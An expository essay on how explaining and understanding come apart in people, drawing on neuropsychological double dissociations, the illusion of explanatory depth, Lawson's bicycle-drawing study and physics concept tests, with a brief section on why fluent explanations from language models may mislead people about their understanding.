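# Dissociations between explaining and understanding in people, and what they mean for judging AI systems

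## Explaining, understanding and how the two can come apart

Explaining and understanding usually go together, which is why teachers test understanding by asking for explanations. But a person can have one without the other. A pupil may memorise that the seasons occur because the Earth's axis tilts and get the mark in an exam, yet be unable to say what season it is in Argentina in July, or what would happen to the seasons if the axis stood upright. A cyclist may know how to turn but be unable to explain it. To turn left at speed, a rider first nudges the handlebars briefly to the right, so that the bicycle starts to lean left. Experienced riders do this routinely, but many of them, asked how they turn left, say that they steer left.

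Psychologists, philosophers and sociologists have studied people who explain well without understanding and people who understand without being able to explain, partly because important decisions often depend on judging understanding by explanation. Oral examiners, job interviewers and patients deciding whether to trust a doctor all take a good explanation as a sign that the speaker understands. How reliable that sign is depends on how often, and in whom, one occurs without the other.

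### Three things that one word can cover

Explaining means giving an explicit account, in words or another form such as a diagram, of how or why something is so. It happens at a particular time, and a listener can write down the account and check it.

Understanding is harder to define. It is a grasp of something that shows in the ability to apply it, make predictions with it, spot errors about it and usually explain it. The philosopher Petri Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, follows Wittgenstein in treating understanding as an ability rather than a sensation or a moment of insight. The ability rests on knowing how things depend on one another, so it lets a person answer questions about what would happen if something were different. The question about the upright axis is therefore a fair test of the pupil, who knows the sentence about the tilt but not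 the dependence it describes.

According to Ylikoski, people can show that they understand something by controlling it, anticipating what it will do, or explaining it to others. Each ability gives a rough measure of how deeply they understand it. For example, the more kinds of breakdown a mechanic can repair, the better the mechanic understands the engine. None of the three is enough as the only test, because nobody can intervene in a past event, and a person may control or predict something without being able to state the principle. Understanding also comes in degrees and covers some aspects of a thing and not others. Most people who use a computer know nothing about its internal workings but still understand something about it, so the useful question is which aspects they understand.

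The sense of understanding is the feeling that one understands something. According to Ylikoski, who draws on the psychologist Frank Keil, this feeling signals when people know enough to stop looking. Complete understanding of anything would take enormous time, so even an unreliable signal is useful. But the feeling doesn't show people directly what they know. They can have it without understanding, as in the "illusion of explanatory depth", where people rate their understanding of how something works higher before they try to explain it than after. They can also understand something without having the feeling.

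A room thermostat shows how explaining, understanding and the feeling of understanding can differ. It switches the heating on when the room falls below the chosen temperature and off when the room reaches it, and the heating runs at the same strength whatever the setting. One tenant has read the leaflet and can repeat all this, but still turns the dial to 30 degrees to warm a cold room faster, which only overheats it later. This tenant can explain the thermostat without understanding it. A second tenant, who has never read the leaflet, sets the dial to 20, leaves it alone, and moves a hot lamp away from the sensor because it would make the heating cut out early. Asked how the thermostat works, this tenant claims to have no idea, and so understands it without explaining it or feeling any understanding. A visitor who is certain that a higher setting makes the heating stronger, and has never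 thought about it further, has only the feeling of understanding.

### Dissociations, single and double

A dissociation is a case in which one ability is present and another that normally goes with it is absent. The idea comes from neuropsychology, the study of how brain injuries change what people can do. Martin Davies (2010) recounts an early example in *Double Dissociation*. In 1955 the neuropsychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber was considering the finding that damage to both temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain, makes it hard to tell things apart by sight. Teuber thought that even if the same damage left the sense of touch intact, this would not be enough to conclude that the damaged area serves vision in particular, because telling things apart by sight might simply be more vulnerable to any damage there than telling them apart by touch.

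Teuber had reason to worry, because Karl Lashley had already shown a similar effect in rats. Destroying more than 15 per cent of the cortex, in any part of it, seriously disturbed a rat's ability to run a complex maze, but rats could lose as much as half the cortex and still run a simpler one. The complex maze is more demanding, which explains the difference without assuming that rats have a separate faculty for each kind of maze.

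The same doubt applies to the pupil who can recite an explanation but not apply it. Perhaps understanding lies on a single scale, where reciting an explanation requires 20 points and applying it requires 60. A pupil with 40 points could then recite the explanation but not apply it, and the case would show only that applying is harder.

Teuber's remedy was to look for the reverse case as well. In a double dissociation, one patient does well on task I and badly on task II, and another does the reverse. H.M. and K.F. are a well-known example from memory research. After surgery on the temporal lobes, H.M. could no longer commit new events to long-term memory, although he could still hold a few items in mind for a short time. That fits a model in which long-term memory needs everything that short-term memory needs and something more. Then Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice described K.F., who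 could hold barely two spoken digits in mind but learned new material over the long term normally. This contradicts any model in which long-term memory is simply the more demanding of the two.

If person A explains an idea better than person B, but B uses it better than A, and this double dissociation is real, it rules out every account on which explaining and using rise and fall with a single thing, however difficult the account takes each task to be. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* gives a short proof, taken from work by Schmidt and Biafora, for two measures under two experimental conditions, and it carries over to two people. Suppose that a person's score for explaining, *E*, and score for using, *U*, both depend on one underlying quantity *p*, so that *E* = *f*(*p*) and *U* = *g*(*p*), and that neither score ever falls as *p* rises. If A explains better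 than B, then A must have more *p* than B. If B uses the idea better than A, then B must have more *p* than A, which is a contradiction.

The proof assumes that *f* and *g* are the same for both people. This matters a good deal outside the clinic, because some people are better with words than others, and two people with equal understanding but different verbal skill will score differently on explaining. So a double dissociation between explaining and using shows that at least two things vary from person to person, but one of them may be only verbal skill.

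A double dissociation also doesn't show that two wholly separate systems are at work. Nick Chater (2003), in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, imagines one person who is allergic to prawns but not peanuts, and another who is allergic to peanuts but not prawns. An investigator who could observe only these reactions might conclude that the body digests the two foods in separate systems, when in fact one system digests both and only some late chemical detail differs. Back-up strategies can produce the same pattern. Healthy people use their legs and right hand both to write on a blackboard and to pick fruit. Someone with an injured right hand can't write on the blackboard but can still pick fruit with the left, while someone with injured legs can't pick fruit but can still write from a chair. Teuber called double dissociation "conclusive proof", but Davies thinks this is logically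 wrong and that the method doesn't need such proof, because researchers infer the best available explanation of a double dissociation, as they do with any other evidence.

### Why exceptions and strong correlations coexist

Two abilities can separate in individual people and still be correlated across a group. Marchina and colleagues asked 30 stroke patients to name pictures and to repeat words they heard. All had damage to a bundle of nerve fibres that links language areas at the side and front of the brain. *Wernicke’s functional neuroanatomy model of language turns 150* reports a new analysis of the scores, which found a correlation of 0.73 between the two tasks, on a scale where 1 means that the scores move in perfect step. Patients who named well generally repeated well too. Yet one patient named 95 per cent of the pictures correctly and repeated only 60 per cent of the words, while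 another named 28 per cent and repeated every word.

The explanation proposed in the analysis is that the bundle contains two adjacent strands, one for naming and one for repetition. A stroke usually damages both, which would explain the correlation, but occasionally damages one much more than the other, which would explain the exceptions. In a computer simulation built on this assumption, damage to one strand or the other gave scores close to those of the two unusual patients. Marchina and colleagues had not measured the strands separately, so their data fit the proposal but do not test it directly.

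Two abilities can be strongly correlated across a group even when some people in it have one without the other. A correlation of 0.73, for example, leaves nearly half of the variation in one score unaccounted for by the other (0.73 squared is about 0.53). So one person who explains an idea fluently but cannot use it does not make explanations worthless as evidence, and a strong correlation across a class does not show whether a particular pupil can use what they explain. The correlation may also differ between groups. It may be strong among people who have worked a subject out for themselves and much weaker among people whose teachers have drilled them in the right phrases.

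### Does understanding need explanation?

Philosophers disagree about whether the ability to explain is part of understanding or only usually accompanies it. Alison Hills's *Understanding Why* (2016) treats it as part of understanding why something is so. If *q* is the reason why *p*, someone who understands why *p* can, in suitable circumstances, follow another person's explanation of *p*, explain it in their own words, draw the conclusion *p* from *q*, and give *q* as the reason when they learn that *p*. They can also do this for a similar but different fact and its reason. Hills calls these abilities "cognitive control". On this account, a pupil who learns from a reliable teacher that the tilt of the Earth's axis causes the seasons, but cannot work out what would happen if the axis were upright, may well know why there are seasons without understanding why.

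Strevens (2013), in *No Understanding without Explanation*, holds that in science, understanding why a phenomenon occurs means grasping a correct explanation of it. This account does not by itself require the person to state the explanation.

Peter Lipton took the other side in *Understanding without Explanation* (2009). Lipton identified understanding with the benefits that a good explanation brings, above all knowledge of causes, and argued that something other than an explanation might supply them. Lipton's example is an orrery, a mechanical model of the planets. Seen from Earth, Mars sometimes seems to stop and drift backwards against the stars, because the Earth, on its faster inner orbit, is overtaking it. A visitor who watches the model turn can see why this happens but may be unable to put it into words. Lipton held that the visitor's understanding is real, and said the same of a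 scientist who has mastered a complicated machine by using it but cannot state what they have learned about its causes. Lipton argued that understanding, unlike explanation, need not be explicit, so "there is such a thing as tacit understanding, but not tacit explanation". "Tacit" here has roughly Michael Polanyi's sense of knowledge that a person cannot fully put into words. Polanyi's example, which *Inferring and Explaining* quotes, is that people can pick a familiar face out of a million but usually cannot tell how they do it.

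The cyclist example does not support Lipton's argument, because he set aside practical know-how and argued only about understanding why. In *The Role of Explanation in Understanding*, Kareem Khalifa accepts the same restriction and grants that the orrery visitor understands, but argues that some explanation would always have given the visitor more understanding. A second visitor who sees everything the first one sees, and can also explain it to an audience, knows which words pick out which causes. Khalifa counts that as further understanding. He also observes that students rarely convince anyone when they protest that their essays fail to reflect the depth of their understanding.

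Khalifa also questions what Lipton counts as an explanation. If a machine expert flips a switch on and off to show an apprentice what it does, and the apprentice catches on, the expert seems to have explained something almost without words. A defender of Lipton can reply that most tacit experts are not demonstrating anything. The number of cases of understanding without explanation therefore depends partly on how broadly one defines explanation. Philosophers disagree much less about the reciting pupil. Reciting alone satisfies neither Hills's list of abilities nor Strevens's requirement of grasp, and Khalifa credits the pupil with only a little understanding that could be deepened.

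### Why the question matters for AI

Language models are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and usually trained further to answer questions. They can explain almost anything fluently, and people naturally take that fluency as a sign of understanding. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, trace this to how abilities go together in people. The capacities to do a task, explain it, predict outcomes and diagnose errors are linked imperfectly, but well enough that seeing one is a fair reason to expect the rest. They call this expected link "cross-capacity integration". A doctor who reads a model's clear account of a disease may therefore trust its diagnosis too. Queloz and Beckmann argue that this inference is riskier with a language model, because it contains many mechanisms working in parallel, and quite separate ones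 may support the explaining and the doing. Their case rests on laboratory findings, mostly from fairly small models, and they do not measure how often users are misled. A model may also contain a sound procedure that weaker mechanisms outweigh, in which case a wrong answer is poor evidence that it lacks understanding.

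## People who overrate how well they understand zippers and bicycles

Most people feel they understand the machines around them, and few ever have to prove it. In 2002 the Yale psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published a series of experiments on this feeling in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, which introduced the term "illusion of explanatory depth."

### Rating a zipper, then explaining it

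A zipper seems easy to explain because most people have used one thousands of times. Each tooth has a bump on one face and a hollow on the other. The slider contains a Y-shaped channel that brings the two rows together at an angle, so that each bump drops into the hollow of a tooth on the opposite row. Once the rows lie straight, the teeth cannot tilt far enough to separate. When the slider moves back, a wedge inside it pushes them apart. Someone who can say only that the slider joins the teeth has not explained how a zipper works.

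Gaviria and Corredor (2024), in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, describe the procedure that Rozenblit and Keil used. Participants learned to use a scale from 1 to 7 through examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, with a crossbow as a sample device. According to Project Syndicate's *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, a 7 means the equivalent of a complete mental blueprint, and a 1 means hardly more than a vague image. The participants then rated how well they understood 48 items, including the zipper and the can opener, and wrote a step-by-step explanation of four of them, in which each step had to cause the next. Next, they answered a question that required understanding the mechanism. For a zipper, the question might be why one bent tooth can make the closed part burst open. They then read an expert's explanation and rated their understanding again on the same scale. Many later researchers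 use a shorter version, in which participants only rate, explain and rate again.

The stages test people in different ways. Writing out the steps shows participants the gaps in their causal explanation. The question can expose a plausible explanation that describes the wrong mechanism. The expert's text gives participants something to compare their explanation with, which people otherwise rarely have because nobody checks their understanding of how a zipper works.

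In studies published in 2002, Rozenblit and Keil found that participants rated their understanding lower after explaining than before. Another team later used two of these studies to calculate the size of the drop, which Gaviria and Corredor give as 0.49 standard deviations. This is a moderate effect, about half the usual spread of ratings around their average. On average, participants found that they knew less than they had thought, but not that they knew nothing.

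To check whether the first ratings were careless because nobody expected to have to justify them, Rozenblit and Keil warned participants in advance that they would face a test. Ratings still fell, but by less, according to a passage from the paper quoted on the science blog Skeptophilia. So carelessness explains some of the overrating, but not all of it. In 2004 Candice Mills and Keil reported the illusion in children too, which means it doesn't depend on an adult's long familiarity with machines.

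### Capital cities, recipes and films

A fall in ratings after a hard task might show only general overconfidence, so Rozenblit and Keil ran the same procedure with other kinds of knowledge. Some participants rated how well they knew facts, such as the names of capital cities, and then had to produce them. Others did the same with procedures, such as baking a cake, or with the plots of films. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), summarising the results in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, report that ratings did not fall for procedures and fell much less for facts and stories than for explanations. If people inflated every rating, or became modest after any test, ratings would have fallen by similar amounts for every kind of knowledge.

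The difference makes sense given how people can check their knowledge before they rate it. Someone who wonders whether they know the capital of Peru can try to recall it, and someone who has baked many cakes can remember doing it. But checking whether one knows how a helicopter flies requires working through the whole explanation, which takes minutes, and hardly anyone does that before giving a rating.

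Ethan Meyers's doctoral thesis, *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding* (2024), describes six experiments in which people rated and re-rated different kinds of knowledge. Like Rozenblit and Keil, Meyers found no illusion for common procedures. Unlike them, Meyers found that ratings fell for the plots of familiar films. Retelling a plot also means connecting events by cause, so in this respect knowing a film may be more like knowing how a machine works than like knowing a list of capitals.

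### What Rozenblit and Keil thought the causes were

Rozenblit and Keil suggested that people mistake seeing a mechanism for understanding it. A can opener's parts are in plain view, while a computer's are inside a case. If people rely on what they can see, they should be surest about devices with visible parts. Zemla and Corral (2024) report in *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* that people's first ratings of their understanding were higher for devices with a higher ratio of visible to hidden parts.

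Another proposed cause is that people confuse what a thing does with how it works. The question "How does this work?" can mean either. Zemla and Corral give the example of someone pairing a phone with a wireless speaker, who wants to know which button to press and has no interest in radio waves. Similarly, a person asked how well they understand a ballpoint pen may answer the easier question of how well they can use one. Rozenblit and Keil tested this with natural phenomena such as tides and earthquakes, which have no designed function to confuse with the mechanism. The illusion appeared there too. It was somewhat larger for devices, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance, and Rozenblit and Keil concluded that the confusion plays only a small part.

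Mechanisms also have levels, and people who understand one level can feel that they understand the level below it. A driver may know that pressing the pedal makes the brakes grip the wheels, which slows the car. That explanation is correct, but it doesn't cover how fluid in a pipe carries the force of the driver's foot to the brake pads. Gaviria and Corredor describe the standard account of the illusion in similar terms, saying that people mistake recognising the general causal pattern of something for being able to explain it in detail. For instance, people may know which disasters scientists link to climate change and so feel that they know how greenhouse gases interact with infrared light.

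Keil has argued that this kind of shallow knowledge is useful because it lets people make good guesses about causes without memorizing details that they can look up or inspect when needed. On this view, people's only mistake is overrating how well they understand.

The standard account doesn't explain why the illusion is larger for some topics than for others. Gaviria and Corredor cite a study by Matthew Fisher and Keil in which university graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own degree, such as the laws of thermodynamics, but not everyday matters such as how WiFi works. This is likely because graduates remember that they could once explain these topics, even after they have lost that understanding. Other researchers have found that people rate their understanding of a phenomenon higher when they hear that scientists understand it, or when they have internet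 access. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (2026) suggests that easy access to AI answers may have the same effect.

### Bicycles on paper

When people lower their rating of their own understanding from 5 to 4, they may have started too high and corrected themselves, or started at the right level and lost confidence. Telling these apart requires a measure of what people know that does not come from their own ratings. Rebecca Lawson, a psychologist at the University of Liverpool, provided one in *The science of cycology* (2006).

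Lawson chose the bicycle because it should be an easy case. Its parts are large and visible, and nearly everyone in Britain sees bicycles often. Even among the participants who rarely or never cycled, 97 per cent had learned to ride and 45 per cent owned a bicycle. People can ride without knowing what the chain does, so Lawson tested only knowledge of how the machine works.

The first group was 81 non-experts: psychology students, people applying to study psychology, and their parents. Each received an incomplete sketch of a bicycle. They rated their knowledge of how bicycles work from 1 to 7, drew in the pedals, the chain and the missing parts of the frame, chose the correct frame, pedals and chain from sets of four pictures, and then rated their knowledge again. Lawson ignored poor drawing skills and counted only errors that would badly impair a real bicycle. Some people joined the front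 wheel to the back wheel with a bar, which would make steering impossible. Others fixed the pedals to the centre of a wheel, or left them unconnected to the chain. The most common mistake was to loop the chain around both wheels, so it would have to stretch whenever the rider turned.

Lawson then repeated the test with three more groups. Beforehand, she told the first group, who were non-experts, to think about what the pedals and chain do and how a bicycle steers. The second were cycling enthusiasts, most of whom rode at least weekly. The third could look at a real bicycle while they answered.

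| Group | At least one error in drawing | At least one error in choosing pictures | Average self-rating before | Average self-rating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81 non-experts | 44% | 40% | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| 94 non-experts told to think about how a bicycle works | 60% | 55% | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| 68 cycling experts | 9% | 13% | 5.4 | 5.6 |
| 58 non-experts with a real bicycle in view | 16% | 12% | not reported | not reported |

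The picture test matters most for this question because it separates understanding a bicycle from being able to draw or describe one. The error rate fell only from 44 to 40 per cent when people just had to circle the right bicycle among four pictures. If they had understood bicycles but been bad at expressing what they knew, most of the errors should have vanished. The pictures even revealed mistakes that the drawings had missed. Only 12 per cent of the first group drew a frame that would prevent steering, but 26 per cent picked a wrong frame from the pictures. So in this case, failing to give a good account was fair evidence that the knowledge was missing.

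The other groups rule out other explanations for the errors. The experts did well, so the task itself was not confusing. The people who could look at a bicycle did about as well as the experts, so most non-experts were willing to make the effort and could draw well enough. The group given a hint to think about function made more errors, which Lawson attributes largely to its larger share of women. Among the non-experts, women made about three times as many errors as men. More experience with bicycles may explain some of that gap, but probably not all of it, because men who seldom rode did about as well as the women among the experts.

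Poor visual memory alone does not explain the mistakes Lawson's non-experts made. People are bad at remembering the look of familiar things that they have no reason to study. Zemla and Corral describe an older experiment in which fewer than half of the participants could pick the real American penny out of fifteen drawings. But nobody can work out from first principles which way the head on a coin faces, whereas anyone who understands that the pedals pull the chain, that the chain drives the back wheel, and that the front wheel must be free to turn can reject the wrong bicycles without having memorised the right one. Lawson's non-experts neither remembered the arrangement nor worked it out, even when the hint prompted them to.

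People did well with a bicycle in view, which suggests where their confidence comes from. They rarely need to remember how a bicycle works, because they can look at one. When they rate their knowledge, they may be rating what they could work out with the object in front of them, without noticing how much they would rely on seeing it.

Self-ratings were only a rough guide to what people knew. People who rated themselves higher before the test tended to make fewer errors, but in the first group the correlation was only 0.43, which leaves more than four-fifths of the variation in errors unexplained. Ratings hardly changed after the test, although several participants said the task had surprised them and one admitted to having had no idea about the structure of a bicycle. The first group's average fell by a tenth of a point, and neither group of non-experts without a bicycle to look at lowered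 its ratings by a statistically significant amount. The experts raised theirs slightly.

Lawson, who dives regularly, also describes swimming out to a boat one evening to fetch lead weight belts for herself and two friends. She put on her own belt, took one of the others in each hand, slipped into the water and sank to the bottom of the harbour. She saved herself by dropping the two spare belts. She had carried such belts for years and knew that hers alone made her only just buoyant, so she could explain afterwards exactly what had gone wrong, but she had not used that knowledge to predict it. This is a single case, but it shows that someone who can explain something correctly when asked may not use that knowledge when it matters.

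### What a fall in the rating measures

If explaining a zipper reveals the gaps in people's knowledge of zippers, it should lower their rating of how well they understand zippers but not their rating for snow. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) reports three experiments that tested this. The experiments were preregistered, meaning that the researchers published their plans before collecting the data, and they recruited participants through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In the first experiment, 240 people rated their understanding of six devices, including a zipper, a helicopter and a quartz watch, explained one of them, and then rated all six again. Their ratings fell both for the device they had explained and for the other five.

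That experiment had no comparison group, so in the second, some participants typed a description of a bedroom instead of an explanation. The third kept this group and covered two devices, two natural phenomena (how snow forms and how earthquakes occur) and two economic questions about trade and immigration. The table shows how far the average rating fell on the 7-point scale.

| Experiment | Topic the person explained | Topics the person did not explain | People who copied text instead |
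|---|---|---|---|
| 1: six devices | 0.39 | 0.54 | no such group |
| 2: six devices | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| 3: devices, natural phenomena, economic questions | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.15 |

Ratings fell even among people who had only copied a paragraph about a bedroom, so some of the fall comes from answering the same question twice. Researchers have long known that people tend to give higher answers to questions about themselves the first time than later. People who hear a question again may also infer that their first answer was too bold, or may have had longer to think. Answering twice accounted for about half of the fall in the second experiment. A study that compares ratings before and after explaining will therefore tend to exaggerate the effect of explaining unless it includes a group that explains nothing.

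Ratings fell further among people who had explained something than among those who had copied text, so explaining still had an effect of its own. But the effect was not tied to the topic, and trying to explain helicopters also made people less sure they understood zippers. Meyers and colleagues warn against concluding that explaining an unrelated thing works better than explaining the thing itself, because the pattern varied from item to item. More people also seem to have dropped out of the explaining group than the copying group, which could inflate the effect if those who stayed were more reflective. Meyers and colleagues think this unlikely, because the effect was smaller in the third experiment, where the imbalance was greater.

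If explaining one thing makes people feel ignorant in general, a lower rating for zippers may have little to do with their knowledge of zippers. Meyers's thesis partly separates this general effect from what people learn about the item itself. Meyers used ChatGPT to grade participants' explanations and compared each grade with the writer's first rating. The more people's first rating of an item they explained exceeded the quality of their explanation, the further their rating fell. There was no such link for items they had not explained. Meyers concludes that a failed explanation temporarily shows people the gaps in their knowledge of the item and also leaves them feeling less knowledgeable about most other things. Only the first effect reflects what a person knows. The second seems to depend on the setting, because the illusion disappeared when Meyers added common procedures to the list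 of topics.

People may also lower their ratings because they reinterpret the question. Before explaining anything, they may take "understanding" to mean being able to use the object. When they are asked to explain it, they realize that the researcher meant knowing the chain of causes. Meyers and colleagues tried to prevent this in their second and third experiments by telling participants at both ratings that understanding meant being able to state how each step causes the next, but ratings still fell.

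Zemla and Corral found that framing can greatly change how well people think they understand a device, even when nobody explains anything. They asked 329 students how well they understood 41 devices. Half of the students saw a photograph of each device whole, and half saw it with its parts exposed, such as a stapler in six pieces or a car with its bonnet up. Those who saw the whole device gave an average rating of 5.37, and those who saw the parts gave 4.22. Ratings were lower with the parts exposed for 40 of the 41 devices, and the spray bottle showed almost no difference. In a second experiment, Zemla and Corral replaced the pictures with true-or-false questions. Students who had answered questions about mechanisms rated their understanding lower than those who had answered questions about functions. Adam Alter and colleagues found the same effect by changing only the wording of the rating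 question. When they asked people how well they understood how the parts of a pen enable it to work, rather than how a pen works, people overrated their understanding less.

Changing the picture produced a gap of more than a point, which is larger than any fall that Meyers and colleagues found after an explanation. This suggests that when people seem to overrate their understanding in everyday life, they are often correctly reporting that they can use a stapler, not judging how well they know its mechanism. As Zemla and Corral recognise, the result does not explain away the illusion in its original form, because Rozenblit and Keil trained their participants to rate mechanisms before they gave any number. Participants who still went back to rating whether they could use the device were making a real mistake about themselves. But the result does cast doubt on the idea about visible parts, since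 exposing the parts lowered people's ratings. Zemla and Corral point out that devices with mostly visible parts also tend to have few parts, and so may be easier to understand. Parts that people see every day may also reassure them more than the unfamiliar insides of a stapler do.

Gaviria and Corredor tested whether social pressure leads people to overrate their understanding. In earlier work they had found a larger illusion on topics that people feel they ought to know about, such as inflation, than on topics such as the stock market. In their 2024 study they expected to find this again, and expected social pressure to have a stronger effect on people who had no spare attention to correct for it. They asked 262 college students to rate their understanding of events in their country's history. Some students gave their first ratings under time pressure while holding patterns of dots and syllables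 in memory. Topics that people ought to know about did not produce a larger illusion, and the extra mental work had no direct effect.

When Gaviria and Corredor explored the data further, they found that students under the heavier load did worse on the memory tasks, and that students who did worse on these tasks showed a larger illusion. Students who did better on a test of careful reasoning showed a smaller one. These results need a fresh test, because researchers who look for patterns after their main predictions have failed usually find some. The reasoning result fits an earlier report by Philip Fernbach and colleagues that people with high scores on the same kind of test overrated their understanding of commercial products less.

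### Does explaining a policy change minds?

In 2013, Fernbach and three colleagues asked people to explain in detail how political policies would work. According to the abstract, which Kling quotes in *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, they then rated their own understanding lower and took more moderate positions. Listing reasons for supporting a policy had neither effect. The claim became well known, and if true it would have given teachers and campaigners an easy way to reduce polarisation. In 2021, Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio repeated the experiments closely and did not find the moderating effect. So there is fair evidence that trying to explain a policy makes people less sure that they understand it, but little reason to expect it to moderate their positions.

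### An error about oneself

The illusion of explanatory depth is an error that people make about their own understanding. Unlike the pupil who can recite why the seasons occur but cannot use the explanation, people who overrate their grasp of a zipper usually cannot explain how it works. They feel that they understand it, and trying to explain it is one of the few things that tests that feeling.

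The test works best when an explanation has an obvious gap. Someone who writes that the slider moves up the zipper and then can't say what happens next will almost certainly notice the problem. People whose explanation is complete but wrong get no such warning, which may be why Lawson's participants barely changed their ratings after making so many serious mistakes. Someone who believes that the chain runs around both wheels can still explain a bicycle from start to finish: the rider pushes the pedals, the pedals pull the chain, the chain turns the wheels, and the bicycle moves. Nothing seems missing until someone asks how the rider steers, which a chain around both wheels would prevent.

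## Physics students who can state a law but not use it

Lawson's participants made mistakes about bicycles because they had never worked out how one functions. By contrast, some physics students can state a law they have learned, and even calculate with it, but do not recognise a situation where it applies.

### Brazilian students and the light off the bay

The best-known examples come from the physicist Richard Feynman, who spent ten months in Brazil in 1951 and 1952. In *Surely You're Joking, Mr. Feynman*, Feynman (1997) describes teaching electricity and magnetism there to future teachers. One day he handed out strips of polaroid, which lets through only light whose electric field points in a certain direction. By turning one strip against another, the students could tell when the two directions matched. Feynman then asked how they could find the direction for a single strip on its own.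 Nobody knew, even after he told them to look at the light reflected from the bay outside.

He then asked whether they had heard of Brewster's angle. They answered at once that it is the angle at which light reflected from a medium with a refractive index is completely polarised, perpendicular to the plane of reflection. They also knew that the tangent of the angle equals the refractive index, which measures how strongly a material bends light.

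That answer contains the solution, because the plane of reflection is the vertical plane containing the incoming and reflected rays, so light reflected from water has a horizontal electric field. Water has a refractive index of about 1.33, so Brewster's angle is about 53 degrees from the vertical. Someone who looks at the glare from roughly that angle and turns the strip until the glare is darkest knows that the strip is now letting through vertically polarized light. The students made the connection only when Feynman told them to look at the bay through the polaroid and turn it.

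In an oral exam, a candidate for the engineering school defined diamagnetism perfectly. He also explained that light passing at an angle through a sheet of material with index N comes out parallel to its original path but shifted sideways, and he calculated the size of the shift. Afterwards Feynman asked him for an example of a diamagnetic substance, and he could not give one. Feynman then asked what would happen to the image of an object seen through a book made of glass if he tilted the book. The candidate said it would turn through twice the angle, which is what happens with a mirror. He had just done the right calculation, but he did not realise that glass is a material with an index.

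These stories come from a memoir first published in 1985, more than thirty years after the events. Feynman was a practised storyteller, the dialogue is his reconstruction, and he does not say how many students could answer his questions. In *Feynman and his lectures on physics teaching in Brazil*, Ildeu de Castro Moreira (2018) describes several visits between 1949 and 1966 and two talks on physics teaching, in 1952 and 1963. Feynman was therefore criticising the teaching in public long before the memoir appeared, but the evidence for the classroom exchanges is still his own account.

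Feynman's general claim is less well supported than his examples. In the 1952 talk he said that no science was being taught in Brazil, but acknowledged that two of his students and one colleague had done well. By his account, both students then said they had been educated abroad, and the colleague said he had learned by reading alone during the war. Feynman concluded that the system had failed completely. But the Brazilian physicist Moysés Nussenzveig, in a note on a collection of Feynman's writings, recalls defending his University of São Paulo thesis a second time in front of Feynman, who passed him. The memoir is decent evidence that some students could recite a law but not use it, but it cannot show how common they were.

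### A test in everyday language

To find out how common such students are, researchers needed questions that students could not answer by reciting a memorised sentence. *Force Concept Inventory* (Hestenes, Wells and Swackhamer, 1992) presents a multiple-choice test of this kind for high-school and university students. The test covers Newton's account of force and motion and requires no calculation. Its questions use everyday words because technical terms can prompt students to repeat a phrase they have learned.

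The wrong options in the Force Concept Inventory are beliefs that students commonly hold. Students can often rule out the wrong options in an ordinary multiple-choice test because they are implausible, but on this test, students who don't understand the physics usually find an option that matches what they think. Their wrong answers therefore show which belief they rely on, such as that heavier objects fall faster.

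One question asks students to compare the forces in a head-on collision between a large truck and a small car. They can answer that the truck exerts the greater force, that the car does, that only the truck exerts any force, that neither does and the car gets smashed because it is in the way, or that the two forces are equal. Under Newton's third law, when one object pushes on another, the second pushes back equally hard in the opposite direction, so the forces are equal.

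When asked which vehicle exerts more force in a collision between a truck and a car, most beginners choose the truck, because the car is damaged much more. But the two forces are equal, and the damage differs because the same force changes the motion of a light object more than that of a heavy one. Suppose the truck has a mass of 20,000 kilograms, the car has a mass of 1,000 kilograms, and each pushes on the other with 200,000 newtons. Acceleration is force divided by mass, so the truck slows at 10 metres per second squared, while the car's speed changes at 200. Students who blame a larger force have mistaken the effect of the force for the force itself. Hestenes and colleagues think these students see the collision as a contest, which the stronger side wins by exerting more force.

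Two more questions describe a car pushing a broken-down truck back to town, first while speeding up and then at a steady speed. In both cases, the car and the truck push on each other with equal force. Many students think that while the vehicles speed up, the car must push harder than the truck pushes back, or the truck would not move faster. But whether the truck speeds up depends only on the forces acting on the truck, which are the car's push and friction. The truck's push acts on the car, so it cannot cancel the car's push on the truck.

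If the car and the truck pushed on each other with unequal force, the pushes would not cancel, and the two vehicles, taken as one object, would speed up with nothing outside pushing them. Hestenes used this argument to help graduate students see their mistake.

The table shows the percentage of students who chose the correct answer. The Arizona students were 612 high-school pupils in ordinary physics classes, and the Harvard students were taking a physics course for science majors.

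| Situation | Arizona, before the course | Arizona, after the course | Harvard, after the course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck and car collide head-on | 21% | 33% | 74% |
| Car pushes truck, speeding up | 8% | 19% | 57% |
| Car pushes truck at steady speed | 35% | 64% | 91% |

The last two rows involve the same law and the same vehicles, but the Arizona pupils were more than three times as likely to be right when the speed was steady as when the car was speeding up. A confusion that Hestenes and colleagues describe would explain this. Students mix up the equal forces that two objects exert on each other with the balanced forces on a single object moving at a steady speed. This happens to give the right answer at a steady speed and the wrong one when the car is speeding up.

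Students can choose the right answer because of a mistaken idea. Swackhamer interviewed 20 students about their answers and found that this happened fairly often, whereas students who understood the concept rarely chose a wrong answer. Hestenes and colleagues therefore treat all but the highest scores as an upper limit on what a student understands.

### Eighty per cent and fifteen per cent

In *Who needs Physics Education Research!?*, a short reply to a critic, Hestenes (1998) reports that nearly 80 per cent of students in a typical university physics course could state Newton's third law at the beginning. By the end, the inventory results showed that less than 15 per cent fully understood it. Hestenes's explanation is that students in exams often respond to the form of technical language rather than its meaning.

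The gap is too large to blame on a few weak students, and a whole course of teaching had not closed it, so being able to state the law was weak evidence of understanding it. But Hestenes gives the figures in a single sentence, without saying how the students stated the law or what counted as full understanding. The inventory has four questions on the third law, and if full understanding meant getting all of them right, the standard was strict. A student with an 80 per cent chance of getting each question right would get all four right only about 40 per cent of the time. The 15 per cent probably leaves out some students who partly understood the law. The figures from Harvard also show that the gap varies a good deal between groups of students.

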